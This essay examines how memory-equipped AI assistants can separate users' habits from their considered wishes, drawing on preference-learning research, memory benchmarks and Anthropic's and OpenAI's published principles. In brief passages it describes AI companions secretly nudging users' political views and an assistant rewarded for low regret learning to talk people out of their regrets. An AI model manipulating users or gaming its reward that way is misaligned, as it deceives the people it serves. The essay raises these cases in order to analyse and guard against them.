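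Each person read one article and reported how they felt about it, so the experiment can't show whether months of such recommendations would leave anyone better off. It does show that people can distinguish a recommendation they enjoy from one they value. An assistant that asked the woman only whether she enjoyed her dinner wouldn't learn whether she valued the recommendation.

### Learning what someone values by asking

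Khambatta and colleagues inferred people's ideals from their ratings of other articles. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) argues that an assistant built on a language model could learn these ideals by talking with the user. It could discuss what the user cares about and use even an indirect explanation of why they don't want to see something. Lazar thinks such a system could help people act on their second-order preferences instead of bypassing their judgement. It would also have less need to track them continuously, and it wouldn't have to belong to the platform whose content it sorts.

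In their later paper, Lazar and colleagues propose that the system should store its description of the user in ordinary language, so that the user can read and correct it. They compare setting up such a system to taking on a human assistant, who can apply one instruction to many situations. The woman could say, "Takeaway is fine on work nights, but suggest something I can cook when I have a free evening." The assistant could not have learned this from her order history, because she has not yet behaved that way.

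Lazar and colleagues cite research in which recommenders with written profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, so a profile that people can read need not make predictions worse, although accurate prediction was never the main difficulty. Lazar and colleagues concede that language models have not yet shown that they can represent one person's values stably over a long period. They also see no easy answer to the problem that talking with the assistant takes effort, when people may just want a suggestion.

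People can also be wrong or unsure about what they want. Morewedge and colleagues would use other evidence alongside self-reports, including search queries and how quickly someone interacts with a system. If the woman says that she has given up on cooking but keeps searching for one-pan recipes, the assistant has reason to ask her about it, but not to conclude that the searches reveal her real wishes.

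### Whose better self?

An assistant that aims at a user's considered judgement may become paternalistic. If it mentions a recipe before her usual order because she would approve of it on reflection, it gives slightly less weight to what she wants now. Lazar accepts that such systems could be "modestly paternalistic" if they are transparent about it. The assistant also can't read out three dinners in a neutral way, since one has to come first.

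These replies justify changing which suggestions come first when she asks an open question, but not making her usual order hard to get when she has asked for it. Transparency is also a limited safeguard because, as Ludwig and colleagues warn, people often go along with a nudge without thinking. If she accepts the recipe without comment, the assistant has learned little about whether she approves of being steered towards it.

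The supposed better self may also reflect the designer's values. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. In their training data, the article with the highest average ideal rating scored 65.1, and personalising the picks raised the score to 68.3. For actual preferences, personalisation raised the score by about twice as much, from 52.5 to 59.1. This suggests that people's ideals were more alike than their tastes, perhaps because they share many ideals or because they tend to give respectable answers. A recommender could therefore score quite well on ideal ratings by offering everyone the same worthy articles while claiming to serve each person's own ideals.

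Letting users write and edit their own statements is a good reply to this objection, but designers still choose what the assistant asks. Asking "What healthy habits would you like to build?" presupposes that the user wants to build healthy habits. An assistant's owner could also change its instructions without telling users. Lazar imagines a billionaire who buys a company that provides AI companions and has them secretly nudge people towards more conservative views. Developers could check for such influence by asking users to describe their aims before they first talk to the assistant. If the aims that the assistant attributes to them months later have become more alike, or have all moved in one direction, the assistant is probably adding some of its own.

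Other people come to reject their earlier ideals. Under Ludwig and colleagues' definition, the woman's wish to cook could have been sound when she expressed it even if her tastes later changed, but the definition doesn't cover how long the assistant should keep acting on it. Asking her again will often settle the matter. If she has cooked for a month and hated it, the assistant should stop bringing it up.

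The assistant faces a harder choice when someone abandons an ideal in exactly the situation it was meant for, such as when a person who asked for help avoiding fast food wants a burger at midnight. Save More Tomorrow suggests a partial solution, because its participants decided in advance what would happen at their next pay rise. Similarly, the person could tell the assistant in advance how to respond if they change their mind. Without such an instruction, the assistant should normally follow the current request, since otherwise it would hold people to anything they once said.

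Asking the user is much less helpful when the assistant has shaped the answer. If the assistant has told the woman for a year that she deserves a night off, she may sincerely say that takeaway suits her, even after careful thought. If it had kept praising home cooking, she could say the opposite just as sincerely. Lazar wants these systems to discuss people's values with them, but also describes the systems as extremely adept at manipulation.

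Ludwig and colleagues propose checking whether a decision survives new information and different ways of presenting the options. This could expose a view that depends on a single persuasive phrase. But a year of one-sided advice might leave a user with a very firm view that conflicts with her earlier values. Questioning her more closely would not reveal this, because she would answer from her present point of view. Developers would need to compare her with similar people who had not received the same advice.

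### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Two large developers have published principles that bear on this target. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*) and uses it in training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", which is close to the idea of considered judgement. In Anthropic's example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. By this standard, an assistant that knows the woman would like to cook more should do more than order her dinner every night.

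Anthropic also says that Claude may voice concerns but should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and should not assume too much about what they "really" want. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives.

The constitution mostly relies on Claude's judgement to balance these aims. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate than fixed rules would. An outsider who sees Claude order the usual takeaway can't easily tell whether it respected the woman's autonomy or neglected her long-term interests.

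OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, last updated in August 2026 according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. That update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when the woman calls herself hopeless in the kitchen. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which summarizes an earlier version, says that models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid "steering users with an agenda", try to understand users' goals, and give critical feedback when appropriate.

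OpenAI puts more emphasis on who may instruct the model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI gives respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom as one reason. This approach leaves a model less room to act on its own theory of what a user's better self would want, but it offers less guidance when the user has conflicting wishes and has given no instruction.

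In the dinner example, the two approaches would often lead to the same behaviour. If the woman asks for her usual order, the assistant should place it. If she asks what she might eat this week, it could mention a recipe or ask whether she still wants to cook.

Anthropic says that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a similar warning about its production models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has since published of how well models follow the Model Spec. These tests can show whether a model's answers agree with the document, but finding out whether the answers serve people well over a year requires studying the people themselves.

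### Testing the effect over months

A developer could first ask new users what they want to keep or change about how they eat, before the assistant has had much chance to influence them. It could then randomly turn memory on for half of those who agree to take part and off for the rest. Random assignment matters because people who turn memory off themselves may care more about privacy or may already be unhappy with the assistant.

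After six months, the developer could compare what people in each group ate, what they now say they want and how much their answers have changed since the start. If many more people in the group with memory on had lost interest in cooking, that would be good evidence that memory contributed to the change. To detect effects the assistant has whether or not memory is on, the developer would also need a third group that doesn't use the assistant.

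The groups would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people whose assistant has no memory regret how they ate, compared with 23% of people whose assistant has one. A standard power calculation gives about 2,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and about 26,000 per group if the difference were only one percentage point. A large company could recruit that many people, but few academic researchers could.

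The stability test that Ludwig and colleagues propose would use a small random sample of users. When these users are about to accept a suggested takeaway, the assistant might show them what they have spent on takeaways that month, along with a 15-minute recipe. It would ask a second sample only to confirm their order, because some people change their minds whenever they are asked. If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second changed their order, the information would account for about 18 percentage points.

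That change could still be a response to pressure. The developer should therefore give another sample of people information that favours takeaway, such as how long cooking and washing up take. If people move in whichever direction the latest message points, they probably don't have a settled judgement for the assistant to serve. Ludwig and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much presentation can matter. When students heard how much an imaginary airline had already spent on a failing project, 85% would have paid to finish it. Most students who did not hear about the earlier spending would have refused to pay the same final sum.

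A choice that stays the same in all of these conditions may still not be a considered one. Someone who ignores every message will appear perfectly stable, and Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect. Developers could exclude people who can't recall the message, but they would have no simple way to exclude people who are merely stubborn.

Asking again weeks later would help separate lasting wishes from passing moods. People tend to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, and Ludwig and colleagues give this as a reason people are too likely to buy convertibles on hot days. The developer should therefore ask at different times. If the woman wants to cook when asked on a Sunday afternoon but never when asked on a weeknight, the assistant has learned when to suggest recipes, which an average of her answers would not show.

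Surveys of regret provide evidence that choices alone can't. Ludwig and colleagues cite a representative survey of Americans aged 60 to 79 in which more than half wished they had saved more earlier in life. But it is easy to wish for more savings without saying what one would have given up. It would be better to ask the woman whether she wishes she had spent an hour cooking on some of those evenings instead of resting. The developer should also ask people who cooked whether they wish they had rested, because an assistant can also push someone into a habit they come to resent.

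People may feel no regret about an option they never heard of, so low regret in the memory group could be a sign of narrowing. To check, the developer could show both groups the same full range of dinners at the end and ask which ones they wish they had known about. The developer should also keep the answers out of the assistant's training, because a system rewarded for low regret could learn to talk people out of their regrets, which may be easier than giving better advice.

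A company will also want to know whether a target other than engagement would drive its users away. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues hints that it might not. People with ideal recommendations said they were slightly more likely to use the service again, scoring 3.48 out of 7 compared with 3.30, even though fewer of them chose the article. But they said so after a single recommendation, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone returned. The Facebook experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues measured real behaviour and found that people interacted slightly more when the platform reduced one kind of engaging content. It lasted three weeks, too short to show whether they would stay for years.

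The developer could measure retention directly by randomly giving some users an assistant that aims at considered judgement and others one that aims at predicted choice, then counting how many in each group still use it after six months or a year. The developer would also have to ask people why they left. If the woman learns to cook, she may need less help choosing dinners and stop using the assistant, and the developer would count her as a lost customer.

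## How can the user model keep habits apart from wishes?

To estimate what someone would choose on reflection, an assistant needs some account of how their actual choices go wrong. Researchers have built models that infer people's values from their flawed choices, but many combinations of values and errors fit the same behaviour. Asking the user is often the simplest way to find out which is right. But the answer can go out of date, and current language models often keep using a preference after the user has dropped it.

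### Working back from flawed choices

Standard methods for learning preferences assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that many human errors are instead systematic. They describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A system could predict very well when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

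Evans and colleagues therefore build the errors into the model. They allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience in which a delay of $d$ multiplies a reward's value by $1/(1+kd)$. Suppose $k$ is 1 and delays are in days. A payment of $110 tomorrow is then worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or $3.44. The person now prefers to wait for the $110, but by the thirtieth day will prefer the $100.

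Some people foresee that they will be tempted and some don't. In one example, two simulated agents, Alice and Beth, both value a vegetarian café above a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Beth expects to be tempted and takes a longer route. Alice's route suggests that she values the café somewhat more, though not by enough to resist a doughnut within reach. If doughnuts were all she wanted, her route would be odd, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Someone who looked only at where she ate would miss this and conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

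The system reasons from choices to explanations with Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ stand for everything it doesn't know about the person, including their values, beliefs, impatience and how random their choices are. After it observes a series of choices $a$,

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

An explanation gains probability if it was plausible to begin with and made the observed choices likely.

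In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as a random slip. Evans and colleagues showed these choices to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split. People can also misread each other's choices, so human judgement is an imperfect standard, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge.

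### Liking or tiredness?

The same reasoning applies to the woman who orders takeaway on weeknights. Suppose the assistant starts by giving a 50% probability to each of two explanations: she likes takeaway best, or she prefers to cook but is too tired after work. Under either explanation, the assistant expects her to order on 80% of weeknights. Over a year, she orders on 200 of 250. Because this behaviour was equally likely under both explanations, each still has a probability of 50%.

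Then she has a free Sunday, feels rested, and cooks without any suggestion from the assistant. If she likes takeaway best, suppose there was a 20% chance that she would cook that evening. If tiredness explains her orders, suppose the chance was 80%. The probability of tiredness is now

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

One Sunday was more informative than 200 orders because the two explanations made different predictions about it. If she cooks on a second Sunday like this, the probability that tiredness explains her orders rises to 94%. If she had ordered takeaway on the first Sunday, the probability that she simply likes it would have risen to 80%.

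These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. Suppose the designers had guessed that a tired person who prefers cooking would order takeaway on 70% of weeknights, and had kept 80% for someone who likes takeaway best. Given the woman's 200 orders, the probability that she likes takeaway best would then be 99.8%. If the two guesses were swapped, the same orders would give a 99.8% probability that she prefers cooking but is tired. A large record can therefore make a system very confident in an explanation that depends on a small difference between two guesses.

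### Why more behaviour may not settle it

This is an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well. Let $p$ be the chance that she orders takeaway, $v$ how much more she values takeaway than cooking, and $b$ the extra pull that tiredness gives it. A common model of choice sets

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v + b.$$

Her orders reveal only the sum. All of the pairs in this table predict that she will order on about 80% of weeknights.

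| How much more she values takeaway ($v$) | Pull of tiredness ($b$) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | She likes takeaway best |
| 0 | 1.4 | She has no preference, and tiredness decides |
| −1.4 | 2.8 | She prefers cooking but is usually too tired |

If she orders on only 20% of free Sundays, and tiredness has no effect on Sundays, then $v$ is −1.4 and the last row is correct. But this holds only if nothing else affects her choice on Sundays. If she cooks on Sundays because her mother phones and asks what she has eaten, Sunday has its own effect on her choice, and the assistant again has one equation with two unknowns.

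In a similar example from Evans and colleagues, an agent who takes Beth's detour may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. A model can only use an observation to distinguish between explanations that its designers thought to include.

In some settings, the assistant can learn what a user wants from behaviour alone. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions with uncertain outcomes, where people's preferences determine which mistake they would rather risk. Under certain conditions, an observer can learn exactly how people weigh the two mistakes, even if they don't decide perfectly. The paper also proves that more uncertain decisions make this easier. For example, if the woman buys fresh vegetables when there is an even chance that she will have to work late, she probably minds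 wasting food less than coming home to an empty fridge. If she buys them when she is sure to be home, the assistant learns nothing about that trade-off.

### What return visits can add

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that you can't tell from a long session whether the user valued the content or was merely tempted by it. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues look instead at when users come back. They assume that content users value keeps bringing them back for a long time, while merely tempting content does so only briefly.

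They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. For one user, the rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate, and the sum covers all earlier visits $t'$. On average, a session triggers $\alpha_1$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through value. The impulse effect fades at rate $\beta_1$ and the value effect at rate $\beta_2$, and the model requires $\beta_1$ to be larger.

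Suppose a tempting session and a valuable one each trigger 0.4 further visits on average, with $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$ per day. About 86% of the visits triggered by the tempting session come within a day, and almost none come after a week. For the valuable session, only about 10% come within a day, and half come after more than a week. The two sessions might have the same watch time, but the timing of later visits would eventually distinguish them.

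The system starts with a numerical description of each item. It uses the user's visits to learn one set of numbers for what tempts that user and another for what they value, and it ranks items using only the second set. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under fairly mild conditions. In tests on synthetic data, their method gave users much more value than ranking by engagement. But the proof assumes that people's visits follow the model, which tests on synthetic data can't confirm.

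The method is better suited to clickbait than to habits. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addictive behaviour, in which someone's visits may no longer depend on how good the last one was. Ordinary habits raise the same difficulty. The woman has gone back to the same takeaway for a year, and a model like this would count those returns as a sign of value. It could also undervalue a good cooking lesson that she never needs to repeat. A more informative sign would be whether she returns to the takeaway after something interrupts the routine, such as a fortnight's holiday.

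### Asking, and when to ask

If the assistant can't tell from behaviour whether a user chose something because they liked it or because they were tired, it can ask. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could learn people's preferences by choosing its own questions. They point out that someone who says they enjoy tennis articles might want to follow tournaments or to improve their serve. A follow-up question can settle which, so the person doesn't have to anticipate the ambiguity.

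The researchers had GPT-4 question some participants for five minutes, using either invented examples for them to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions. Others wrote a short description of their preferences or, for article recommendations, labelled existing articles. The model then predicted how each person would answer new questions about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

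Answers to the model's questions were often more informative than the descriptions or labels. Participants reported that answering took no more effort than the alternatives, and often less. The questions brought up considerations participants had not thought of, which is useful for someone who has never considered why she orders takeaway.

The experiment shows that asking can be efficient, but its participants were paid and had set aside the time. Someone ordering dinner at nine may not want to answer questions, and five minutes for each area of her life would soon add up. The researchers also tested predictions against what people said immediately afterwards, which measures how well the model learned their stated preferences. Those may differ from what people would want on an ordinary weeknight or after more thought.

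Li and colleagues describe the designer's problem as minimising a weighted sum of the user's effort and the model's mistakes. This suggests a simple rule for when the assistant should ask a question. Suppose a suitable suggestion is worth 1 to the woman, an unsuitable one is worth 0, and the effort of answering a question is worth -0.1.

- If the assistant considers liking and tiredness equally likely, a guess is worth 0.5 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 if her answer is reliable, or 0.7 if it is right only 80% of the time.
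- If the assistant is already 95% sure, a guess is worth 0.95, and it should not bother her.
- If a mistake about her allergy would cost 100, even a 1% chance of error has an expected cost of 1. That is ten times the cost of asking.

The assistant also has to judge when to speak up without being asked. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this, among other things, by giving assistants the histories of simulated users across six apps. When there was no reason to interrupt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 42.5% and 48.0% for staying silent, depending on how it accessed the history. The Gemini and Claude models scored between 79% and 89%. When a message might have prevented a mistake, such as taking a train to the wrong airport, no system scored above 12.5%.

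These scores are for alerts and updates, not questions about preferences, but they are a reason to be cautious about letting an assistant raise such questions unprompted. It would be safer for the assistant to ask when the user has already made a request. When the woman asks on a Sunday what she might eat this week, the assistant can ask whether she would still like to cook.

### When a preference goes out of date

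Suppose the woman takes a new job and now gets home at five. She mentions the job while asking for help with a contract and says nothing about dinner. If the assistant had attributed her orders to tiredness, it should now doubt that explanation and has good reason to ask about cooking again.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice changes of this kind. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one history, a restaurant owner wants gentle stories when she needs emotional support. After a series of events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she later asks for a confidence boost before a debate, the model has to choose between five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

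The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which made guessing harder and helps explain the scores below chance.

The main results give only modest evidence that models keep relying on old preferences. Average accuracy was nearly as low for preferences that had not changed (27.9%) as for those that had (25.1%). The models chose the old preference in 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. Most of that excess came from questions generated with OpenAI's o3, for which the rate was 38.2%. The rates were 25.7% and 24.6% for questions generated with the two other models.

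A smaller test with 200 questions and two newer models is more revealing.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Selecting the relevant conversations didn't help, but stating how the preference had changed did. The models seem to have had trouble working out what an event implied, even when they had the right text. People could usually work it out. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions, though their task was easier because they knew which preference to consider. Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra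 answered about half of the questions wrongly, so it had other difficulties too.

Searching the history for similar text was less effective than picking messages at random. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number at random would have found it for 22.1%. The woman's assistant would probably retrieve her old takeaway orders and miss the message about her new job.

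A new job also doesn't always change what someone wants. To make the benchmark realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, both beforehand and two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a two-point threshold, the share was 45.7%. These figures include changes that would have happened without the event, and most participants worked in data annotation or AI training. The results support checking with the user after a major event, but not replacing the old preference automatically.

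### Preferences that expire

Some preferences are temporary, such as wanting advice about cruises until a planned cruise is over. PersonaMem-v3 includes questions asked after such an interest has ended. Its 200 simulated users are based on more than a million social media interactions over 30 days, which GPT-5.5 expanded into fuller lives with messages, calendars and conversations.

GPT-5.5 did best on these questions, scoring about 80%, when it used a written summary that it had kept updating. It scored 73.1% when it read the full history and 56.9% with Mem0, which stores short extracted facts. It still relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of answers with the summary, and in 51.4% with Mem0. Mem0's facts had dates attached, so recording a date is not enough to stop a model from using old information.

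Written notes improved results here but worsened them in HorizonBench, possibly because the tasks differ. A summary that leaves out a finished cruise can help a model stop mentioning it, but leaving out such details can also remove clues to a new preference that the user never stated.

The simulated users in PersonaMem-v3 are also less like individuals than the source data might suggest. To protect privacy, the creators of the original data pooled the histories of about ten people with similar interests and sampled new users from each pool. When one of these users seems to lose interest in something, it may be partly because several people's behaviour was mixed together.

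### A sample record

A user model could store the woman's three facts as follows. The dates and numbers are invented. The last column shows whether research supports each field or the field is a design inference, meaning a reasonable choice that these studies have not tested.

| Field | Nuts | Weeknight takeaway | Cooking more | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Constraint | Habit | Wish | Design inference |
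| Source | She said so | 200 orders on 250 weeknights, 160 of them after the assistant suggested it | She said so once | Evidence |
| Date | 12 November 2025, repeated 3 March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | 14 June 2026 | Evidence that it matters, but also that it is not enough |
| Confidence | Treat as certain | High that she will order; 50% that she would choose it when rested | High that she said it; unknown whether she still wants it | Evidence for separating these questions; the numbers are design inference |
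| Context | Anything she will eat | Evenings after work | Not stated, so ask | Design inference |
| Expiry | None, unless she corrects it | Review if her job or hours change | Ask again after three months or a major change | Evidence that old preferences cause errors; the timing is design inference |

The source field has the strongest evidence behind it. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, shorter notes had lost the assistant's corrections, and recording who had said what greatly reduced sycophancy. For the habit, the source field also includes what the assistant offered, because her acceptances are hard to interpret without it. Jiang and colleagues infer deeper motives for their simulated users and keep similar details about each one, such as how many interactions support it and over how many days. These details make each inference easy to inspect, and they remove the weakly supported motives.

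The type determines how much evidence an entry needs. In PersonaMem-v3, an explicit action that supports a preference counts as one point and an implicit one as half a point. A long-term preference must reach 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term one needs only 3. These thresholds make sense for guessing tastes from scrolling, where a single action is weak evidence. But the woman's wish would score one point and be dropped, and her allergy might be dropped too. A single clear statement of an allergy or a wish should be enough to create an entry.

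The software also needs to protect constraints from later summarising. When Jiang and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite its own memory, each update dropped or rephrased about 14% of the lines. At the standard size limit, about 83% of the facts survived in some form. That loss may be acceptable for her taste in music but not for an allergy, which the software should keep in a separate field that the summarising model can't change.

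The user model has to attach each confidence score to a specific claim. The assistant can be nearly certain that the user will accept a takeaway on Tuesday and still have no idea whether she would choose one if she were rested. A single score of 95% for "likes takeaway" would combine these two claims, and the Bayesian example depends on keeping them separate.

When an entry reaches its expiry date, the assistant should ask the user about it rather than delete it. The woman may not have mentioned cooking since June because nobody has asked her about it. Until she answers, the software can label the entry "not confirmed since June" whenever it passes the entry to the model. The HorizonBench test suggests that plainly stating what has changed would also help, although the sentence added in that test gave the correct new preference, which a real assistant wouldn't have.

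When she mentions the new job, the software could therefore add to its record that she now gets home at five and mark both the habit and the wish for review. The next time she asks for dinner ideas, the assistant could ask whether she still wants takeaway as her usual weeknight dinner. If she says yes, the record should show that she has now chosen it, and the assistant can stop treating tiredness as the likely reason. If she says that she would like to cook on Wednesdays, the software can add the day to the wish, a detail it could not have learned from her orders. She should also be able to see and correct these entries without waiting for the assistant to ask.

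## How can the assistant offer more than the familiar?

An assistant that applies every entry in its user model to every request will narrow its suggestions, even if the model separates habits from wishes. It first has to decide which memories are relevant to the request. Current AI models often get this wrong, although a simple instruction helps some of them a lot. Ranking methods can then make the options more varied, and the assistant can explore by suggesting things it has rarely offered to see whether the user likes them. The best evidence that exploration benefits people over time comes from a video platform, and only part of it applies to an assistant.

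### Does this memory apply?

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests this decision. In one example, a user asks for audio to help them sleep. The software retrieves the user's preference for music with a strong rhythm, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

RPEval pairs everyday requests with stored preferences and labels each pair by whether the assistant should ignore the preference, let it support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. A language model wrote the requests, then invented preferences to fit each label. This produced 8,255 cases, and people checked a sample of them to create a test set of 953.

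The table shows how often people and four models chose the correct label when there was only one preference to consider.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models did worst when they should have ignored the preference, even though the researchers had told them to judge whether it applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. But the smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score, so the table doesn't show a clear trend.

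They then built RP-Reasoner, which tries to work out what the user meant before the assistant answers. Let $q$ be the request, $m$ the stored preferences and $i$ a possible intention. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m).$$

Here $P(q \mid i, m)$ is the chance that someone with this intention would word the request this way, and $P(i \mid m)$ is how plausible the intention is given only the stored preferences. RP-Reasoner ranks the intentions on each measure instead of calculating the probabilities. A language model predicts how the user would have worded the request under each intention, and ranks the intentions by how closely these predictions match the real request. It also ranks the intentions by plausibility. RP-Reasoner adds the two ranks and picks the intention with the lowest total.

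Suppose the woman who orders takeaway on weeknights asks on a Sunday what she might eat this week. The ranks below are invented.

| What she may want | Rank by wording | Rank by plausibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only takeaways like her usual | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Her usual alongside other dinners | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dinners unrelated to her usual | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If she had wanted only her usual, she would probably have asked for it, so that is the least plausible reading of her request. Her year of orders makes it the most plausible intention, but the mixed list has the lowest total.

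In RPEval's harder tests, each request comes with several preferences. RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly in 24.0% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best of three simpler prompts. On failures collected from a large commercial assistant, it was fully correct in 73.4% of cases, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary prompt and 12.6% for a prompt that reminded the model to judge whether each memory applied. Feng and colleagues say that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of these failures, but its improvement over the ordinary prompt was much smaller.

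A similar reminder worked much better in *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ten models the memories of ten invented users and asked for formal messages, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax agent. The memories included preferences such as jokes, emojis, bold text and nicknames, and human annotators had decided which ones suited each message. The researchers measured how many suitable and unsuitable preferences each model applied, then repeated the test on four models with an instruction to use only the suitable ones.

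| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction removed about 85% of Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes and reduced its use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points, though Yoon and colleagues stress that it does not fully solve the problem. A more serious limitation for dinner suggestions is that the benchmark tests only tone and style. Recognizing that a joke doesn't belong in a loan application is easier than recognizing that a takeaway habit needn't fill a week of dinners. On PRISK, asking models to check whether they needed the personal context nearly eliminated irrelevant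 details in some cases but restored only some of the missing options.

Researchers assigned the correct answers in both of these benchmarks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model answered each question twice, once with nine memories retrieved from the person's profile and once without them. The researchers then trained a model to predict which answer the person would prefer.

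This model compares the two answers on a set of features, 12 in one version. They include how relevant the memories are to the question, whether the memories justify the answer's assumptions about the user, and how long the answers are. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of differences between the answers, the predicted probability that the person prefers the one with memory is

$$p = \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}),$$

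where $\mathbf{w}$ holds a learned weight for each feature, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

The model was right in 72.8% of 291 comparisons where people had a clear preference. A language model given the question, the memories and both answers was right in 58.1%. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference, so a much higher score may not be possible.

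The study also found that automatic judges overvalue memory. In these comparisons, people preferred the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while a language-model judge chose it 67.2% of the time and a standard reward model 81.1%. Training an assistant with either judge would probably teach it to use memories more often than people want.

The new model gives the most weight to the number of headings and the length of the answer, with relevance third. It may therefore favour a long, well-organised list of takeaways over a shorter answer that includes a recipe. The researchers have tested it only on existing answers. To use it for a live decision, an assistant would have to write both answers before choosing one.

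For now, the most practical approach is probably for the assistant to check explicitly which preferences fit the request before it answers. When a model in BenchPreS correctly left out preferences, its reasoning often listed them one by one, compared each with the recipient and the task, and excluded those that didn't fit. The woman's assistant could do the same on Sunday, keeping her usual order as one option among others. Her nut allergy should be exempt from this check because it always applies to her meals.

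### Choosing dinners that differ

An assistant that scores each dinner separately can still return three versions of the same one. Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998 for search results and summaries, builds a list one item at a time and penalises candidates that resemble items already on it. If $S$ is the list so far, the score for candidate $i$ is

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\text{sim}(i,j).$$

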